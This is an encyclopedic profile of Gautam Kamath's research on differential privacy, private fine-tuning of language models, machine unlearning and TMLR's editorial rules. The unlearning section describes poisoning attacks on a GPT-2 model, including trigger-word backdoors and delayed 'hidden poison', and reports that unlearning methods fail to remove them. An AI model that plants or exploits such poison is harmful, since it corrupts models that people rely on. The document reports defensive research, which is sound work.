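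It is accurate because the estimator is robust. If an answer has a low score, the estimator would give roughly that answer after a few changes to the data. A few changes can't move a robust estimator far from the truth, so every answer with a low score is close to the truth. Answers far from the truth have high scores and tiny weights. But there are many more of them, especially in high dimensions, so the dataset must be large enough for the exponential penalty to outweigh their number.

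To estimate the mean of a Gaussian with identity covariance to within an error of α, the method needs about *d*/α² + *d*/(αε) + *d* log *R*/ε records, which is optimal up to constant factors. With *d* = 100, α = 0.1, ε = 1 and *R* = 1,000, and ignoring the constants, the three terms are 10,000, 1,000 and about 700.

Pure privacy requires the set of possible answers to be bounded. Changing about half of the records can move a median anywhere, so no answer has a score much above 500 in the example with 1,001 values. If the range of possible answers were unbounded, their total weight would therefore be infinite, and it would be impossible to draw one.

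A second version of the conversion drops this condition but gives only approximate privacy. It excludes answers with high scores, and gives no answer if even the best score is too high. The estimator must be robust in the worst case, because privacy has to hold for all data, even though accuracy matters only for well-behaved data. This means that a limited number of changes to any dataset must either leave the estimator's answer nearly the same or make it reject the data.

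The University of Waterloo's summary, that "any robust estimator can be converted to a private one", leaves out these conditions. The private estimator may also need more data than necessary. When the error must be small in each coordinate separately, the general analysis gives a data requirement with a term of *d*/(αε). For constant ε, a closer analysis of a suitable estimator replaces this term with one that grows like *d*^(2/3)/α, but the term *d* log *R*/ε remains.

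Bun and colleagues had already scored candidate distributions by the number of records that must change in 2019, and Hilal Asi and John Duchi had studied a general version of this method. Hopkins and colleagues added the proof that robustness alone is enough for accuracy. Asi, Ullman and Lydia Zakynthinou independently found the same conversion and published it in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (2023). Kristian Georgiev and Hopkins had already shown a partial converse, that an algorithm with pure differential privacy is robust if its chance of failure is small enough.

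### Versions that run in polynomial time

The general conversion is not a practical algorithm. Computing a single score seems to require searching all possible datasets, and drawing an answer with the right probability may be hard even when the scores are known.

Kamath, Singhal and Ullman showed in *Private Mean Estimation of Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (2020) that about *d* records are enough to estimate a *d*-dimensional mean under pure differential privacy, but their algorithm took exponential time. At STOC in 2022, Hopkins, Kamath and Majid presented the first polynomial-time algorithm that needs only about *d* records, up to logarithmic factors. It works for any distribution with a bounded mean and a variance of at most 1 in every direction.

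Their algorithm starts with a rough estimate and repeatedly moves it towards the true mean. To choose a direction, it scores each one by how many records lie well beyond the current estimate in that direction. If the estimate is far off, at least 90% of the records lie well beyond it in the direction of the true mean, and any direction with at least 80% is good enough. The exponential mechanism can pick such a direction privately.

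Picking a direction quickly is the hard part. The paper replaces the score with an approximation from the sum-of-squares method, which turns a hard search into a larger but convex problem that a computer can solve. One record still changes the new score by at most 1, and a high score still indicates a good direction. The new score is also concave, so the algorithm can use known methods to draw a direction in polynomial time. Much of the convex problem and its analysis comes from research on robust estimation.

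The 2022 paper on the general conversion extended this approach. Its polynomial-time version for pure privacy works if the possible answers form a bounded convex set and the score meets four conditions:

- changing one record changes the score by at most 1;
- the answers that score below any given level form a convex region;
- a computer can calculate the score to high precision in polynomial time;
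- a computer can also find an answer with a nearly minimal score in polynomial time.

Hopkins and colleagues built scores that meet these conditions for the mean and covariance of a Gaussian. Their algorithms, which also tolerate corrupted data, were the first to learn high-dimensional Gaussians privately in polynomial time with a nearly optimal number of records. Earlier polynomial-time methods that were both private and robust needed at least about *d*^3.5 records, while these need about *d*². In 100 dimensions, ignoring other factors, that is 10,000 records instead of 10 million. Another group independently achieved a similar dependence on the dimension, but needed more records for a given accuracy and level of privacy.

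A polynomial-time algorithm can still be slow in practice. In the algorithm for means, computing one score involves optimizing a square matrix with *n* + *d* + 1 rows for *n* records in *d* dimensions. With 10,000 records in 100 dimensions, the matrix has about 100 million entries, and the algorithm has to compute many scores.

### Private learning without robustness

These results left open whether private learning depends on robustness in general. In October 2026, Kamath and six co-authors proved that it does not, at least for approximate privacy. *Actually, All Learnable Distribution Classes Are Privately Learnable* (Afzali, Ashtiani and colleagues, 2026) shows that if an algorithm can learn every distribution in a class to any desired accuracy from finitely many samples, then an approximately private algorithm can too. Earlier work had shown that some learnable classes stop being learnable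 if the data may come from a distribution slightly outside the class, and the new theorem applies to those classes too.

The method splits the data into groups and runs an ordinary learner on each. The learned distributions are close but not identical, so the method can't take a vote on them directly. Instead, it generates an artificial dataset from each distribution, using the same random numbers every time, so that close distributions usually produce the same dataset. It then takes a private vote to choose the most common dataset and trains the ordinary learner on it. Each person's data is in only one group, so it affects only one vote.

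The theorem qualifies an earlier result of Kamath's. *Not All Learnable Distribution Classes are Privately Learnable* (2024), which he wrote with Bun, Argyris Mouzakis and Singhal, describes a class that an ordinary algorithm can learn to a certain fixed accuracy but a private algorithm can't. The two results are consistent because no algorithm can learn that class to every accuracy. The new method needs the ordinary learner to be much more accurate than the final answer, which raises the number of samples required. If a class takes *d*/α² samples to learn without privacy, the bound with privacy grows like *d*³/α⁴.

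AI models found the first proofs. Two of the authors independently obtained a proof for countable sets of outcomes by prompting OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and an internal version of Google's Gemini found a similar algorithm. The authors checked the proof, extended it to general sets of outcomes with further prompting and their own derivations, and wrote the paper themselves. They also traced the main ideas to earlier work by other researchers.

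## Positions on privacy in AI models and on research publishing

Kamath's theorems show that protecting privacy can reduce accuracy only slightly when data are plentiful. This is harder to achieve with language models because they have so many parameters, so researchers often use public pretraining, in which they first train a model on openly available data without privacy protection, then on sensitive data with protection. Kamath helped to show how well this works, and a year later he co-wrote a prominent critique of it.

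### Fine-tuning language models privately

Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of examples, computes a gradient for each one, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error. DP-SGD, the standard private version, also shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length, to limit each example's influence, and adds Gaussian noise. The total noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so it can overwhelm the signal in a large model.

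Kamath and his coauthors, most of them Microsoft researchers, reduced this noise in *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Yu, Naik et al., 2021). They left the pretrained parameters unchanged, added a small number of new ones, and applied DP-SGD only to those. One version used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), an existing technique that corrects a large table of weights by adding the product of two thin tables. If the large table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, two thin tables of width 16 hold 32,000 numbers instead of a million. The noise can then change the model in only a few directions, and the model keeps most of what it learned in pretraining.

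They presented the work at the 2022 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). On four language-understanding tasks, a model called RoBERTa-Large averaged 90.3% accuracy with privacy (ε = 6.7) and 93.4% without it. The best earlier private result was 83.9%, though part of the improvement came from using a larger model. Privacy also reduced accuracy less in larger models. On one task, accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points for RoBERTa-Large and 4.1 for a smaller version, which surprised the researchers because more parameters usually mean more noise.

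A guarantee with ε = 6.7 is loose because it allows one person's data to multiply the probability of an outcome by about 800, although this is a worst case and the actual leakage may be much smaller. The guarantee also covers only the fine-tuning data. Yu and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that the pretraining data might raise privacy concerns too, but argued that the pretrained models were already public, so any loss of privacy had already happened.

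### The case against public pretraining

Kamath took a much less relaxed view in *Position: Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*, a paper he wrote with Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich and Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind. It appeared as a preprint in 2022 and won a best paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2024.

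They first cited figures showing why public pretraining is attractive. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, private training from scratch reached about 39% accuracy with ε = 8. After pretraining on four billion images from the web, a model reached 86.8% with ε = 1, about as good as the best model trained on ImageNet alone without privacy.

Their main objection is that people may regard data on the open web as sensitive. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, could complete the phone number of a real man, Peter W., who had included it in a report to the government. A company could fine-tune GPT-2 on its users' chats with strong differential privacy and advertise the result as privacy-preserving. If the model then printed Peter's number, the guarantee would still hold because it covers only the chats, but that would be unlikely to reassure Peter. GPT-2's training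 data also included a long private conversation whose participants probably didn't know anyone had recorded it.

The factual premise is sound, since models do memorize and repeat personal details from the web. Defenders of public pretraining can reply that the harm lies in the original publication and that private fine-tuning adds nothing to it. Yu and colleagues make a similar point in their footnote. Tramèr and colleagues answered that a model can do harm by spreading a detail far more widely than an obscure web page does, much as a person does harm by compiling a stranger's scattered personal details, even if each was already public. They called this a moral argument, not a legal one.

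The defenders are right that fine-tuning adds little to the leak, but their reply doesn't address what a company may fairly call "private". Tramèr and colleagues worried that misleading labels would erode trust in differential privacy even where it protects everyone's data, as in a census. They pointed out that the distinction would be hard to explain to the public, since people already find differential privacy hard to understand without having to sort their data into two tiers. They suggested pretraining on carefully curated data, or on data whose owners had consented, and left open whether this would work as well.

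They also object that benchmarks can overstate the benefit of pretraining. Researchers often pretrain a model on ImageNet and then treat CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, as the private data. Every CIFAR-10 category also appears in ImageNet, so the model can already recognize cats before it trains on the private images. CLIP, another OpenAI model, scored 96.2% on CIFAR-10 without using any of its training images, which amounts to perfect privacy. Some experiments even used a proprietary Google collection as the public data and ImageNet, which any researcher can download, as the private data.

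Truly sensitive data may look quite different from web data. Tramèr and colleagues cited a model pretrained on web images that did only slightly better than guessing on a medical task. After their preprint appeared, other researchers pretrained models on public images, fine-tuned them privately on medical images including chest X-rays, and came close to the best non-private results. Tramèr and colleagues accepted this as evidence against their worry, but added that the study had not tried private training from scratch, so it was hard to tell how much pretraining had helped. The objection is therefore convincing for CIFAR-10 but much less certain for medical data.

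Finally, they argued that public pretraining works best with very large models, which don't fit on a phone or laptop. A company might protect the people in its training data and still require every user to send private messages to an outside server. At the time, a typical language model designed for phones had about 25 million parameters, 100 to 10,000 times fewer than the models used in research on private fine-tuning. This objection has weakened the most since then, and they later noted the rapid development of capable small models. It still applies to any task that only a very large model can do.

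### Learning new facts privately

Tramèr and colleagues had called for benchmarks that look more like real private data. In June 2026, Kamath and nine co-authors released *ContinuousBench* (Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether a model can learn facts that could not have been in its pretraining data. The paper studies synthetic text, artificial documents that an organization could share instead of the sensitive originals. The usual way to produce it is to fine-tune a language model on the originals with DP-SGD and have it write new documents.

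They built two collections. Geminon contains articles about invented creatures similar to Pokémon, and News contains articles published after the model's training data ends. They plan to replace both every quarter, before new models can learn the answers. The questions ask for simple facts, such as a creature's type, that appear in about 200 separate records in Geminon and at least 200 in News. Differential privacy allows a model to learn such facts because they don't depend on any one record.

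The same model, a version of Google's Gemma 3, generates the synthetic text and is then trained on it, so any improvement must come from the private data and not from a stronger model. The table gives the accuracy of the four-billion-parameter version.

| What the model trained on | Geminon | News |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 1.1% | 14.1% |
| Original documents | 96.4% | 70.4% |
| Synthetic text without privacy | 92.5% | 65.5% |
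| Synthetic text, ε = 100 | 13.7% | 20.6% |
| Synthetic text, ε = 10 | 3.9% | 5.8% |

Most of the knowledge disappeared even at ε = 100, which offers almost no formal protection. At ε = 10, the model did worse on News than it had with no further training. Yet the private text still looked much like the originals. Its Geminon score, where 1 means most similar, fell only from 0.83 without privacy to 0.73 at ε = 10. Liu and colleagues suggested that DP-SGD especially impairs the learning of facts because rare names and numbers tend to produce large gradients, which DP-SGD shortens.

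They also fine-tuned the model privately on the original documents instead of synthetic text, and the results were only slightly better. Much of the problem therefore comes from private training itself.

These results support the worry about benchmarks. Private fine-tuning does well at judging whether a film review is positive, which a pretrained model can already do, but does badly when the private data contain something new. However, recalling facts is a demanding test, and the experiments used fairly small models and about 200,000 training examples. On News, private synthetic text began to help with facts that appeared in roughly 600 or more records. The 2021 results still hold for the kind of task that Yu and his co-authors tested.

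### Removing poisoned data from a trained model

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen data from a model after training, for example when someone invokes the right to be forgotten under European law. Retraining the model without the data is certain to work but takes a lot of computation, so researchers have devised approximate methods that take less. Many of these methods have not been proven to work.

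Kamath has studied unlearning mainly through data poisoning. *Hidden Poison*, a 2023 paper he wrote with Jimmy Di and others, showed that unlearning can help an attacker, who can plant poison that does no harm until someone asks for other data to be deleted. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues examined whether unlearning can repair a poisoned model.

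They trained models on partly poisoned data, gave each unlearning method the exact set of poisoned examples, and compared the resulting model with one retrained without those examples. They tested eight methods and allowed each up to 10% of the computing power used in the original training. The models were an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews. In most experiments, 1.5% of the training data was poisoned.

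Some of the attacks lowered the model's overall accuracy, and others made it misclassify particular images or any review that contained a trigger word. The researchers also invented an attack to detect whether a model has forgotten a training example. They added random noise to some training examples and kept a record of it. If a model has learned from a noisy example, its gradient at the clean version is slightly correlated with the noise, and this correlation disappears once the model has forgotten the example.

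None of the eight methods removed every kind of poison. In one experiment, a general attack had cut the image classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Training it further on only the clean data raised this to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% of a retrained model, but the same method usually failed against targeted attacks and the tracer. Another method, which wipes the last few layers of the network and retrains them, lowered the accuracy to 43.3%.

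The common test of unlearning uses a model's error on an example to guess whether the model trained on that example. Most of the methods passed this test, but the tracer showed that they had not worked. An auditor who relied on the common test could therefore approve a model that still depends on the deleted data.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggested two reasons for the failures. Poisoned examples move a model further than ordinary ones do, so undoing the change takes more computation. They also move it in directions that training on clean data barely affects. The evidence for both reasons comes from linear and logistic regression, so they are less certain for whole neural networks.

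*MUBox* (2025), a more hopeful evaluation by other researchers, found that unlearning has potential as a remedy for poisoning, but that its success varies greatly with the attack. Pawelczyk and his co-authors had not tested the method that best combined removal with accuracy against falsely labelled images. It is therefore too strong to say that unlearning "fails" with every method and against every attack, but neither study found a method that is reliable against all attacks.

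Kamath and his co-authors concluded that unlearning methods are not yet "ready for prime time", and kept that judgement when they revised the paper in January 2026. They want researchers either to prove that a method works or to test it much more thoroughly. According to his homepage, Kamath gave talks on unlearning at the Vector Institute in July 2025 and at Imperial College London in January 2026, and agreed to co-present a tutorial at ICML that summer. He does not seem to have made any public statement in his own name on AI safety more broadly, the risks of advanced AI or AI-generated mathematics.

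### Editorial and conference roles

Kamath has been an editor-in-chief of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) since at least December 2024, when he co-wrote its annual report. In June 2026, TMLR listed four other editors-in-chief: Laurent Charlin, Yoshitomo Matsubara, Naila Murray and Nihar Shah. The journal began in 2022 as an alternative to the big machine learning conferences. Robertson explains in *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?* that it has no fixed submission deadlines, sets no limit on how many papers it accepts and publishes its reviews.

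He joined the ICML board in July 2025 for a three-year term. In October 2025 he announced that he was a communications co-chair for ICML 2026, and in March 2026 that he was chairing the committee for ICLR 2026's outstanding paper awards. As of April 2026, his homepage listed no role at ICLR 2027. Before he and Shah were fellow editors, they co-wrote a paper on correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers in peer review without revealing the reviewers' identities.

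### TMLR's new rules

TMLR received about 100 submissions a month in 2023 and 150 in 2024, according to the *2024 TMLR Annual Report* by Cho, Kamath and colleagues (2024). By June 2026 it was receiving nearly 800 a month, according to figures in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* by Jessica (2026), a contributor to the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. The editors-in-chief jointly announced several changes in response to this growth and to the spread of AI-written papers.

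On 17 June 2026 they introduced a limit on how many papers each author can submit in a year, citing the rapid growth in submissions. This could help break what Jessica calls the "review death spiral". When reviewers are overloaded, their decisions become less reliable, so careless papers have a better chance of acceptance and authors have more reason to submit them.

A quota restricts careful, prolific authors as well as careless ones. ICLR chose a narrower rule for 2027, which limits each person to one paper with no author qualified to review. About 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 were of this kind. The rule targets people who add to the reviewing load without sharing it, but it doesn't limit an experienced researcher who submits dozens of papers.

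On 4 July TMLR's editors began an experiment in which every submission receives one AI-generated review in addition to the usual human ones. The AI review covers only soundness, leaving other judgements to people. Wilder, an area chair at the NeurIPS conference, gives some support for this division in *What's next for machine learning peer review?*, writing that language models now assess soundness better than the average reviewer does.

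King and Worthington (2026) go further in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They found AI reviews better on every measure they could construct, even against unusually good human reviews. Li (2026) objects in *Is AI review better than human review?* that they used ChatGPT as a judge, which may favour other AI systems, and that the editors they consulted had not read the papers as closely as a reviewer would.

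Li's main complaint is the burden on authors, who normally have to answer a review point by point. He describes an AI review that raised more than 30 points about one paper. The largest trial so far, at the AAAI-26 conference, gave an AI review to each of nearly 23,000 papers. In a survey, authors preferred the AI reviews in more categories than they preferred the human ones, but said the AI reviews' main faults were weak judgement of the big picture, nitpicking and excessive length. Authors did not have to answer the AI reviews point by point, so the trial doesn't settle Li's complaint.

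TMLR's restriction to soundness should help reduce nitpicking, but an AI can nitpick about soundness too. AI reviewing tools can also be easy to manipulate, as Ananya (2026) reported in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*. Keeping the human reviewers gives TMLR some protection against that.

In August the editors gave clear writing more weight in their acceptance criteria. On 1 December they announced further changes, which take effect in January 2027. TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) explains that AI can now do much of the methodological work in a paper, so a single paper is worth less than before. Each author will have to describe in a sentence or two how the submission fits into their wider research plans. The editors hope this will discourage people from producing one paper after another, though they won't enforce the requirement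 strictly.

TMLR's editors will also expect more of each paper. Until now, a paper roughly had to be more interesting than a typical class project. They will now count a paper as a class project if an AI agent could produce it from a few generic prompts. They encourage authors to add public tools or interactive graphics, and will relax the journal's anonymity rules to allow this, though reviewers who know who wrote a paper may judge it by the author's reputation.

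Under the most unusual change, some authors will have to pass an interview before their paper goes to reviewers. The change grew out of an exercise that Shah described in September 2026. He invited authors to discuss ten submissions that were headed for rejection, and most could not answer basic or technical questions about their work. The editors object to authors taking credit for work they can't take responsibility for.

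An automated system will conduct the interviews, using questions based on research into educational testing. The editors say they evaluated the questions in an experiment with human subjects. Shah's ten papers were already heading for rejection, so they don't show how common the problem is among submissions in general. The system will also have to distinguish authors who don't understand their own paper from those who are nervous or being interviewed in a second language.
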